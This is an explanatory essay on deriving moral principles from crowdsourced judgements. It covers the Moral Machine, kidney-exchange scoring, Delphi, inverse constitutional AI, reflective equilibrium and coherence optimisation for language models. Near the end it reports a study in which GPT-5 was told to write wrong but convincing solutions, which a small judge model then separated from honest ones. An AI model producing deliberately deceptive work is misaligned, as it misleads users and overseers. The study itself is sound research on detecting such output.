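Besides making choices and saying what she wants, the phone user, like anyone else, can judge cases in which she has nothing at stake, such as whether a stranger should have kept a promise. Some researchers hope to learn moral principles by collecting huge numbers of these judgements. They accept that any single judgement may be careless or depend on the person's mood, but they take a pattern that holds across thousands of judgements to be a principle that people hold, or something that will serve as well as one.

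Taking the majority verdict of many people can correct for random slips, but only if the slips are independent. Suppose each person gives the verdict their principles imply 70% of the time and otherwise slips at random. The majority verdict of 101 people is then wrong less than once in 10,000 times. But if a shared prejudice gives each person a 60% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, the majority of 101 people will be wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely.

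In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls proposed putting many moral cases to many people and looking for patterns in their answers. He never did this, and nobody could have done it on a large scale before the internet.

### Forty million accidents

The largest collection of such judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each accident had two possible outcomes, depending on whether the car swerved. The accidents differed in nine factors, including how many people were on each side, how old they were and whether they were crossing legally.

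Because the site mixed the factors in many combinations, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. Being young rather than old raised a character's chance of survival by 49 percentage points, so in a direct choice visitors spared the young about three times in four. The other strong preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer.

About 493,000 visitors also gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. The preferences varied more between countries, which fell into three clusters according to how strongly their visitors held each one.

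It may be wrong to act on a pattern in people's judgements even if it is general. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age. Visitors to the Moral Machine also showed a preference, though a weaker one, for sparing executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that refuses to favour children must expect a backlash when a car kills some, but they don't argue that governments should follow public opinion on such points.

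*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a way to use these data to decide what to do in new accidents. For each voter, the system learns a model that gives a probability to every ranking of the possible outcomes. It then combines these models into one and applies a voting rule. Outcome A "swap-dominates" outcome B if every ranking with A above B is at least as probable as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. The paper's main theorem is that, for standard models, all the common voting rules accept an outcome that swap-dominates every other.

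This is an advantage, since different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. But the rules agree here because the system has already replaced the voters with one summary model, and averaging the preferences of people who disagree creates other problems. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of dominance and raises the practical concern that people might lie about their preferences or vote several times.

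### Who gets the kidney

A kidney exchange helps patients whose friend or relative is willing to donate a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. Two such pairs can swap donors, and longer chains of pairs are also possible. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgements to break these ties.

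They began by asking 100 people which features of a patient ought to count and which ought not. Age came first (80 mentions in favour and 10 against), followed by health-related behaviour such as drug use, and then general health. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably increased its mentions. Another 289 people then compared imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These features gave eight kinds of patient, and each participant judged all 28 possible pairs.

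The researchers fitted the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each kind of patient i has a score p(i), and

P(i chosen over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

This is the noisily rational formula again, with p equal to exp(βv). The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a score of 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission had a score of 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the healthy patient about 81% of the time (1/1.236). The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer had a score of 0.003.

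The scores measure how reliably people choose one patient over the other. Nearly everybody might agree on a choice that they think matters only slightly, so, as Freedman and colleagues point out, a score four times as high doesn't mean that people think saving the healthy patient is four times as important as saving the one with cancer. The participants also never had to choose between, say, two younger patients and three older ones. The algorithm therefore first finds the largest possible number of transplants, and uses the scores only to choose among solutions that achieve it.

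In simulations of five years of matching, the standard and adapted algorithms both found a match for about 62% of pairs, but the adapted one matched the most favoured patients nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this difference was among pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed very little. This is reassuring, because the evidence supports the order of the patients much better than the size of the gaps between their scores.

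The researchers present the method as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. Later work has dropped some of their simplifications. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses differences between people's preferences, and researchers have also asked the same people about the same kidney cases in repeated sessions to see whether their answers change.

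### Delphi

The kidney study needed only three features because the researchers had fixed the subject in advance. In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model intended to predict moral judgements about almost anything. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by American crowdworkers (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Many of these items were rewordings or combinations of others, so people made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements.

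Delphi handled changes of context well. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On judgements held back from training, it matched the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4. All these models are now old. Much of the gap between Delphi and the GPT models may have come from learning how these crowdworkers use labels such as "rude" and "okay", since GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of its training data. The rest of the data, more than a million items, added about six percentage points.

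Delphi's errors were often strange. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that it had trouble with illegal acts and, for example, excused running a red light when in a hurry. It also struggled with the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs", and called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.

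Jiang and colleagues tested for prejudice more systematically. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements, and about 6% of those about people's wealth or social class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the figure fell to 0.2%. So some of the errors may have described the world as it is, where poor people often don't enjoy their rights.

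### Whose principles it learned

If Delphi could judge new cases, it must have learned something general. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tried to identify what that was by giving Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks. They reworded each item several times because Delphi's answers depended on phrasing.

Delphi's answers gave more weight to personal autonomy than to religion or community. Of five moral concerns, they ranked care and fairness highest and loyalty lowest. They agreed with every item stating that everyone's welfare matters equally, and with none stating that harming someone can be justified for the greater good. In surveys, this pattern is typical of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi mostly reflected the views of the people who had labelled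 its data. This is plausible, although for some datasets Fraser and colleagues had to infer who the labellers were from what is known about crowdworkers in general.

They then used the questionnaire results to predict Delphi's answers to longer stories, with mixed success. Delphi rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, and it rejected sacrificing one person in eight similar dilemmas. But it accepted pulling a switch that would kill one person instead of five. People who care mainly about autonomy and harm tend to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi rejected the acts in all five such stories. It also rejected 11 of 16 merely odd acts, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

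The questionnaires therefore describe Delphi's average tendencies better than its answers to particular cases. The same is true of people, who don't follow their own principles consistently either. Fraser and colleagues are less willing to excuse this inconsistency in software that would apply the same judgements to everyone. They also ask what a machine should do if 70% of people think an act is right and 30% think it is wrong. A model of public opinion can represent this split accurately, but somebody still has to decide whether to follow the majority.

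### Turning judgements back into principles

Any principles Delphi had were spread across 11 billion numbers, so Fraser and colleagues had to study it by asking it questions. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to recover principles that a person can read. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues instead start with the judgements and look for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those judgements as possible. They use people's choices between two chatbot answers. Most of these choices aren't strictly moral, but the method could be applied to moral verdicts.

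It has five steps:

1. Generate. A language model sees each pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Cluster. The system groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. Subsample. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. Test. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the system counts how often the principle picks the right answer, picks the wrong one or is irrelevant.
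5. Filter. The system drops principles that do more harm than good or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the n with the most right answers minus wrong ones.

On a set of ordinary human preferences, a language model with a constitution did about as well as one told only to pick the better answer. This was a weak test, because the model already shared most of the preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in the data, so that the rejected answer counted as preferred. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices in 65 new pairs of answers when given a constitution learned from 65 other pairs, and 27% without one. On the full dataset, the figures were 61% and 34%.

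The constitution clearly contained information about the preferences in the data. But with only two possible answers, reversing the unaided model's choices would have scored about 73%. Compressing the preferences into a few sentences lost some of the information already in the model's choices.

Different constitutions can also reproduce the same data about equally well. Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs the longer answer is also the more detailed one. "Prefer longer answers" and "prefer more detailed answers" then pick the same answer in those 90 pairs, and if people's choices in the other ten split evenly, the two principles score the same. They would pick different answers in a new pair where one answer was longer only because of padding, but the data contain too few such pairs to show which principle people follow. The random choice in the third step may determine which principle is kept,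 and the language model can interpret either one in more than one way.

Small samples make this worse. Findeis and colleagues wrote personal constitutions for two people, one of whom had made only nine choices. Nine choices between two answers can form only 512 patterns, and English can express far more than 512 plausible principles, so many principles must fit equally well. Findeis and colleagues therefore warn that a constitution that fits someone's choices doesn't show how the person made them. This problem is milder than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it would help to add more pairs chosen to separate length from detail.

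### Moral theories as curves

Moral philosophers have a similar problem when they look for a principle that fits their judgements about cases. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers compares their work to building scientific models. A moral model takes in descriptive facts, such as how many people are on each track, and outputs a prediction about what is right. Like many models in biology, it can be useful without being exactly true. It can also overfit, as any model can, by fitting the noise in its data as well as the pattern.

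Suppose the phone user judges eight broken promises. For each one, we subtract the hours that keeping the promise would have taken from the hours the friend lost, which gives −6, −4, −2, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. She excuses the first three and the one at 3, and condemns the rest. Suppose also that her real principle is to condemn a broken promise when the friend lost more time than keeping it would have taken, and that she misapplies it one time in ten. The table shows how well three candidate principles fit her verdicts, and how many verdicts each would match on average if she judged the eight cases afresh.

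| Principle | Verdicts it fits | Expected matches next time |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise is always wrong | 4 of 8 | 4.8 |
| It is wrong if the friend lost more | 7 of 8 | 7.2 |
| It is wrong if the friend lost more, unless the difference is three hours | 8 of 8 | 6.4 |

The principle that promise-breaking is always wrong is too simple and misses a class of cases. The principle with the three-hour exception fits her judgements perfectly but predicts worse than the same principle without that exception, because the exception reflects a slip rather than her morality.

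We don't know whether the verdict was a slip, but we can estimate the odds. If she slips one time in ten, she is nine times as likely to excuse the promise at 3 if the exception is real as if it isn't. Suppose we began at 50 to 1 against such an odd exception. One verdict leaves the odds at more than 5 to 1 against, but a second, independent one would put them slightly in favour. If she slipped three times in ten, each verdict would multiply the odds in favour by only 7/3, and we would need five verdicts to make the exception more likely than not. Hanson's *Why health is not special* uses this reasoning to advise that, in medical ethics, we should prefer simpler principles the more error we expect in our intuitions.

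Powers thinks that philosophers don't do enough to avoid overfitting. They usually look for laws without exceptions, so when someone finds a counterexample, they feel obliged to revise the law. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, calls this sort of method error-fragile, because one mistaken counterexample is enough to make philosophers reject a true theory. The criticism seems fair, though a philosopher could reply that nearly everyone firmly agrees about many counterexamples, such as secretly killing one patient to save five with his organs, so these are unlikely to be mistakes.

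Statisticians check for overfitting by testing a model on new data. In ethics, as Powers acknowledges, it isn't clear how to check a model's predictions against the moral facts, because we can only collect more judgements. Testing on new judgements will expose the exception at three hours, but a model that has learned a prejudice most people share will still score well. Delphi's 92.8% has this limitation, since the same kinds of people supplied the training and test data.

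More data won't help either if the model has the wrong form. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who chose between patients by working through a few yes-or-no questions. They then fitted a model to these choices that adds up weighted features. Even when an algorithm picked the most informative comparisons, the model kept making a fairly large number of errors.

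Smoothing moral judgements also needs a justification. A scientist ignores a bump in a curve because the instrument probably mismeasured something real. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, argues that revising intuitions for the sake of a simpler theory most naturally presupposes moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that intuitions can get wrong. Without such truths, there may be no reason to revise them. In the promise example, the woman's verdict could instead be wrong about her own usual principle. That justifies discounting a slip, but not a judgement that she makes every time and that merely conflicts with a simpler theory.

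### The objection that there is no curve

The verdict at three hours may not have been a slip. The friend may have let her down the week before, a detail missing from the table. Particularists think that further details like this can always change a moral verdict, and that no finite set of principles could capture what a morally competent person knows.

Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and not in another. If you lend me a book, that is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but it is no reason at all if I find out that you stole it from a library. We could add "unless the lender stole it" to the principle that we should return what we borrow, but that exception will have exceptions too. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully we write a moral code, applying it mechanically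 will sooner or later give a result that we can see is wrong. On his view, a good person sees what matters in each situation without working it out from a code.

Dancy's examples don't prove that the exceptions to moral principles never end. There might be only a few hundred, which is too many to list in a philosophy paper but few enough for a computer to handle. McDowell's claim is stronger, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish it except by seeing attempts to write a moral code fail.

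A different reply to the particularist comes from machine learning, where a learned model needn't be a short principle. Delphi had no rule about killing bears, but the effect of adding "a child" to the sentence depended on whether the bear was killed to save the child or to please it. This is the kind of dependence Dancy describes. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations in which extra details changed a simple act, and Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's. When they also counted the size of the change, agreement was 74.5%.

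This is good evidence that a machine can learn much of our sensitivity to context without anyone writing it down. But it doesn't refute McDowell, because a trained network is still a fixed procedure that a computer applies mechanically. The network's mistake about genocide and jobs is the kind he predicted, and any sane person would avoid it without a rule.

### What it costs to do without principles

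If a hospital uses the kidney scores, a patient can learn that she lost a tie because she is 70, and can argue that age shouldn't count. The hospital can then drop age and recompute the scores. With a model like Delphi, it would be hard to find out that age had decided the case, or to remove its influence. Freedman and colleagues argue that we want to know not only that an act is wrong but why, because otherwise we can't justify a controversial decision or check whether the system is working properly.

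Correcting Delphi took a lot of work. Jiang and colleagues selected about 78,000 questions from its public website, many of them about race and gender, and had at least three people check each answer. Retraining on the results cut the error rate on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%, but nobody could identify the belief that had changed, or tell which prejudices remained without testing for them.

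They also built a hybrid that breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on each, and adds verdicts from ten written rules, such as "do not kill". It then looks for the overall judgement that leaves the fewest contradictions. A user can see which parts and rules led to the result, and can change a rule. The hybrid did 3.7 percentage points better on provocative questions from the public and 2.0 points worse on ordinary ones. That loss seems worth accepting because users can see what went wrong.

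A constitution in plain English is even easier to read and edit, but its explanations may be false, since people may have chosen the longer answers for some other reason. Deleting a bad principle changes only the judgements of systems that use the list. Another model already trained on the same data may have learned the same bias in a form that is harder to find.

All these corrections require someone to decide which judgements are mistakes. Jiang and colleagues assumed that every group of people has every human right, and counted any disagreement as an error. Few readers will object to that assumption, but it didn't come from the crowd's judgements, which it was used to correct. Rawls came to a similar view of his own proposal. By 1971 he held that when principles and judgements conflict, we should sometimes change the principles and sometimes reject the judgements, even ones that most people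 share.

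## Reflective equilibrium

The core of the method that Rawls called reflective equilibrium is correcting judgements as well as explaining them. Someone who uses it starts with her judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that would account for them, and usually finds that no reasonable set of principles fits them all. She then gives up whichever principle or judgement seems less credible, and continues until her principles and judgements agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

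A person may condemn a broken promise on Monday and excuse it on Friday. People who learn principles from millions of judgements treat such a conflict as noise, but in reflective equilibrium it gives her a reason to think about promises again. An observer who wants to know her principles has to wait until she has done so, or work out what she would conclude.

### From logic to ethics

Nelson Goodman described this kind of adjustment in the 1950s, when he asked what justifies the rules of deduction. He answered, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, that rules and particular inferences justify each other. We amend a rule if it yields an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this justification is circular, but he considered the circle virtuous.

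Goodman said the same about induction. As *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains, he held that a prediction is justified if it follows the rules of induction, and that the rules are valid if they accurately describe the inferences people accept. One objection is that people accept bad inferences. Many gamblers, for example, think black is due after a run of red. Most of them also believe something that conflicts with this, such as that earlier spins don't affect the next one, and Goodman's method can correct them only because they do.

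Rawls had proposed a similar method for ethics in 1951. He suggested looking for principles that match the verdicts of competent judges, meaning people who are reasonably intelligent, well informed and sympathetic to the interests of others. The principles were mainly meant to explain these judgements, although he already allowed that a convincing principle might show some of them to be mistaken. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he adopted Goodman's idea of mutual adjustment and named it reflective equilibrium.

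Rawls counted only considered judgements. According to Lenman's *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology* (2015), Rawls excluded judgements we make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when our own interests are at stake. Suppose that on Friday the phone user excused the broken promise an hour after breaking one herself. She should then set Friday's verdict aside, and the conflict disappears. If she was calm and had nothing at stake on either day, both verdicts count, and she has to find a relevant difference between them or give one up.

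Lenman thinks the filters have one purpose, to pick out judgements that are stable under reflection. We discount what we think when frightened because we often stop thinking it once we calm down. The demand for confidence is harder to defend, since bigots are often very confident, and hesitation may be the first sign that a judgement is wrong. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) reports that the philosopher Wibren van der Burg would drop this demand.

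### Narrow and wide

A person reaches a narrow equilibrium when she finds principles that fit her considered judgements, after correcting a few of those judgements. Rawls wanted a wider equilibrium, in which she considers every set of principles she might plausibly adopt and the philosophical arguments for each. She may begin with a tidy version of common sense and then be persuaded by an argument for utilitarianism to abandon much of it.

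In 1979 Norman Daniels gave wide reflective equilibrium its standard form by adding background theories to the judgements and principles. These include accounts of what a person is, how societies work and how people form their opinions. Daniels wanted the theories to have independent support, for example from psychology or economics. Otherwise they might be the same moral judgements in another form, and agreement with them would count for little.

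Facts can change principles in the same way. Brun and colleagues describe an example that Manuel Cordes takes from British law, which used to bar courts from retrying a case. Once DNA tests could show, long after a trial, that a verdict was wrong, the rule clashed with what people thought should happen in such cases. It was abandoned without anyone needing a new view of guilt or punishment.

### A model with a score

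These descriptions don't specify how much misfit is tolerable, or when to give up a judgement rather than a principle. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) answered such questions by building a formal model that a computer can run.

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts, which may be verdicts on cases or general claims. She can't accept a sentence together with its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways, and she may have no view on some sentences. Her theory, T, is a set of sentences that serve as her principles. It must be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from it. C0 stands for the commitments she began with. The score of any combination is

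Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1.

Account measures how well the theory's content matches her current commitments, and faithfulness measures how much of C0 she has kept. Both are calculated by adding up penalties sentence by sentence over the list.

| Measure | What has happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The theory takes a side and she has no view | 0.3 |
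| Account | She takes a side and the theory is silent | 1 |
| Account | She and the theory contradict each other | 1 |
| Faithfulness | She has formed a view where she had none | 0 |
| Faithfulness | She has dropped an initial commitment | 1 |
| Faithfulness | She has reversed an initial commitment | 1 |

Each measure is then 1 − (total penalty ÷ N)², where N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one. Because of the square, a small misfit lowers the measure only slightly, and each further one lowers it by more. With four sentences, the first full penalty lowers the measure by 0.0625 and the second by another 0.1875.

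Systematicity is high when a theory's few principles imply many sentences. It equals 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences the principles imply)². A theory with one principle scores 1, the maximum, while a theory with three principles that together imply only four sentences scores 0.75. An empty theory scores 0.

The person starts with the commitments C0 and alternates between two steps. She first adopts the theory that scores highest given her current commitments, then adopts the commitments that score highest given that theory. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. She stops when neither step changes anything.

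The score never falls because her current theory is always one of the candidates, and the best candidate must score at least as well. The same goes for her commitments. She keeps what she has in a tie, so every change raises the score and she can never return to an earlier position. A finite list of sentences allows only finitely many positions, so she eventually has to stop.

She may not stop at the best position, because she changes only her commitments or her theory at each step, never both. In 500 simulations with random initial commitments, Beisbart and colleagues found that 95% of runs ended at the highest possible score. In three-quarters of these, the commitments also matched the theory's content exactly, which they call a full equilibrium.

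### Giving up the bystander

One example applies the model to four sentences from an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The article is about trolley cases, in which someone can save five people, but one other person will die as a result.

1. A judge may not have an innocent woman framed and put to death, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
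3. A bystander must not push a fat man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. Suppose a woman accepts the three verdicts and has no view on the principle. We use weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

She first looks for a theory. The principle in sentence 4 conflicts with her view on the bystander (a penalty of 1) and implies a view where she has none (0.3). Account is therefore 1 − (1.3 ÷ 4)², or 0.894. She could instead turn her three verdicts into three separate principles, which would fit her commitments better but be less systematic.

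| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let five die if saving them requires killing | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| The three verdicts as separate principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.909 |
| Only "the bystander may divert the trolley" | 0.669 | 1 | 0.818 |

The principle wins, and she now revises her commitments to suit it.

| Commitments | Account | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the three verdicts as they are | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
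| Accept the principle but still let the bystander divert | 0.938 | 1 | 0.966 |
| Accept the principle and suspend judgement on the bystander | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| Accept the principle and forbid the bystander to divert | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She ends up forbidding the bystander to divert the trolley. No other theory fits her new commitments as well, so she stops.

The woman in the model may have corrected a mistake or lost a piece of moral knowledge. She gave up her verdict because it didn't fit her other judgements, without learning anything about bystanders. Thomson, who had long defended the bystander's right to divert the trolley, changed her mind in the same direction in 2008, but she had an argument. She argued that a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself wouldn't have to do so, and that if he isn't willing to sacrifice himself, he may not sacrifice the workman.

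The result also depends on which principles are on the list. Suppose we add a fifth sentence, that one may redirect a threat from five people to one, but may not use someone's death as a means of saving others. This implies all three of her verdicts and contradicts sentence 4. With the same weights, she adopts the new principle, keeps every verdict and reaches a perfect score of 1. Giving up the verdict now looks like a loss caused by having too few principles to choose from. Rawls was right to ask for a search through all the plausible principles, though nobody can be sure of having completed it.

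The weights also affect the result. They come from a search for settings that often lead to a full equilibrium, not from a view about how much a moral conviction should count against a neat theory. With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the woman initially prefers three separate principles, keeps her verdict on the bystander and stops with a score of 0.95. She could score 0.994 by accepting the principle in sentence 4, but she never does, because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time.

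### Tidying up a prejudice

Critics have suspected that the method mostly confirms what people already think. Peter Singer objected in 1974 that it makes morality too subjective, and Richard Brandt complained in 1985 that it seemed "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

The model illustrates Brandt's charge because it contains only logical relations, so any four sentences related in the same way produce the same result. Suppose a man thinks that a landlord may turn away people of a certain faith and that a school may too, but that a hospital must not. If sentence 4 is now the general principle that anybody may turn them away, the calculation is unchanged. He adopts the principle and decides that the hospital may turn them away as well, which makes his views more coherent, with a final score of 0.994, but makes him a worse person.

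The usual reply is that his dislike of the group would not survive so easily in a wide equilibrium. If it rests on false beliefs about them, good social science should undermine it, and psychology may help explain where it came from. Lenman, for example, imagines feeling moral unease because a friend often cycles to work, and then learning that a hypnotist had trained him to feel disgust at the word "often". He would drop the judgement at once. He also knows that evolution probably explains why people care about children, but this doesn't make him care any less.

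Appealing to background theories is a good reply to the worry about prejudice when the prejudice depends on a mistake of fact. Beisbart and colleagues can build this reply into their model by letting background theories limit which sentences fit together. But a background theory can only help someone who accepts it and who also has a view about which origins discredit a judgement. For example, a man who thinks his upbringing was sound will not doubt one of his dislikes because he learns that it came from his upbringing.

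The method's conservatism can also be measured, at least in simulations. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two deliberately conservative ways of revising one's views. "Streamlining" finds the smallest set of axioms that yields a person's initial commitments and adopts whatever follows from them. "Simplistic adaptation" leaves a consistent set of commitments unchanged and drops a commitment at random from an inconsistent one. Across 11,250 simulated set-ups, the model did better than these for some weights and worse for others, and it did well when account and systematicity had most of the weight.

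Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative. The simulations show that it needn't be, and that the pressure to change comes largely from the demand for a good theory. But they don't show that the changes are improvements, since a person can move away from his initial views, as the man with the hospital did, without improving them.

Lenman accepts that the method is conservative in one sense, but this doesn't worry him. He argues that we can't start from nowhere, so we start from the moral culture we have and use some parts of it to criticise others. This seems right, within limits. The man could reject his principle this way if his culture also taught him that the sick deserve care whoever they are, and if he holds that belief more firmly than his principle. The model can't represent this, because it treats all commitments as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues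 say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add.

### Training as reflection

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers of language models have arrived at something like reflective equilibrium without intending to. On his account, the text a model first learns from corresponds to raw moral reactions, with all their contradictions. Human ratings and hand-picked examples correspond to considered judgements, because people have filtered them. The written constitution and the model's trained habits correspond to principles. Law, ethical theory and psychology supply the background, and testers who try to provoke bad behaviour are looking for counterexamples.

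The comparison is suggestive but loose. For example, Brophy lists constitutions both as principles and as background theories, which are supposed to check each other. He also acknowledges larger differences. A language model doesn't endorse anything in the way a reflecting person does, so the developers do whatever reflecting takes place. They mostly want safe behaviour, and sometimes just want to avoid bad publicity, whereas reflective equilibrium is supposed to justify moral beliefs.

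Brophy's best point is that constitutional AI lacks part of reflective equilibrium. When the model's answer conflicts with the constitution, training changes the model, but in reflective equilibrium the conflict might also be a reason to change the constitution. Brophy suggests software that scores how well a model's judgements, its principles and various ethical theories fit together, and that prompts people to review the constitution when conflicts persist. He hasn't built or tested it. The software would also face a practical version of the trolley problem, because a low score would show that something should change but not what.

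### Coherence without principles

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, do have a working system, and they present it partly as a way to make reflective equilibrium usable in machine learning. They drop the distinction between principles and judgements. A language model gives one answer to each question on a list, and the system looks for the set of answers that fit together best. Coherence is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, taking each answer in the light of the ones before it:

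coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody has it on only one. The other 70% split evenly between four combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, at 17.5% each. If we guess separately for each food, mustard (35%) is more likely than mayonnaise (30%) on burgers, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, with a coherence of −1.74 against −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. With the sign reversed, these figures are the number of bits needed to record the answers, so more coherent answers also compress better.

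Trying every set of answers would take far too long, so the system picks a question, removes its answer, has the model answer it again given the other answers, and repeats this many times. Qiu and colleagues show that a debate between two copies of a model is the same procedure with only two entries, the case for a claim and the case against it.

Why should answers that fit together be true? Suppose we know the right answers to N questions chosen at random, and pick the set of answers that best combines agreement with these and coherence. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the share of right answers in the whole set is at least

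1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) ÷ N), where G = 2L + 1.44

and L is the number of bits the model needs to record the true answers. Take N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. If the truth takes 100 bits, the guarantee is about 80%. If it takes 1,000 bits, the guarantee falls to about 37%. So coherence is a good guide when the truth already looks likely to the model, and a poor one when the truth would surprise it.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is that, among methods that penalise answers for being hard to compress, the best guarantee comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the true answers. They take this to be a pretrained language model, since it has learned from the most data. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns a lower limit on accuracy in very unlucky cases, so another method could still do better in ordinary ones, and that they haven't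 compared theirs with the alternatives. In practice they also optimise coherence alone, without a separate term for known answers, and it is a conjecture that this is equivalent to including one.

The experiments are encouraging but small. A language model with a billion parameters answered 100 school mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. On new problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, but picking out that round required knowing the answers. The researchers had to keep mixing in answers based on the starting point, because otherwise the system sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of answers that were coherent but bad.

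In another test, a very small model judged GPT-5's solutions to hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 had written some honestly and others to be wrong but convincing. The small model found the deceptive solutions more probable when it judged each solution alone. But honest solutions to related problems raised each other's probability more than deceptive ones did, and a score based on this separated the two kinds much better. This is a striking result for such a weak judge, but the deceptive solutions were written on instruction, and false statements lead to contradictions more readily in mathematics than in most subjects.

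### Coherence and correctness

All these tests had right answers to check against, and none involved moral questions, where the only available check may be more moral judgements like those used as input.

Qiu and colleagues think their method would not settle on a coherent but false set of beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory, because a pretrained model has absorbed so much evidence that most false systems will conflict with it. They add that people came to see slavery as wrong when it proved inconsistent with universal human rights. But a slaveholder could also remove the inconsistency by denying that the rights were universal, as many did. The inconsistency showed that people had to give up one of the two beliefs, but they needed something else, such as sympathy for the people enslaved, to decide which one.

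Incoherence is good evidence of error, since beliefs that contradict one another can't all be true, but coherence is much weaker evidence of truth. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a person starts with five consistent commitments, and two principles that contradict each other would each account for three of them. At most one of the principles can be true, but they lead to equally high scores, so she adopts one at random. Simulations of people with different starting points also raise the question of whether they would end up agreeing.

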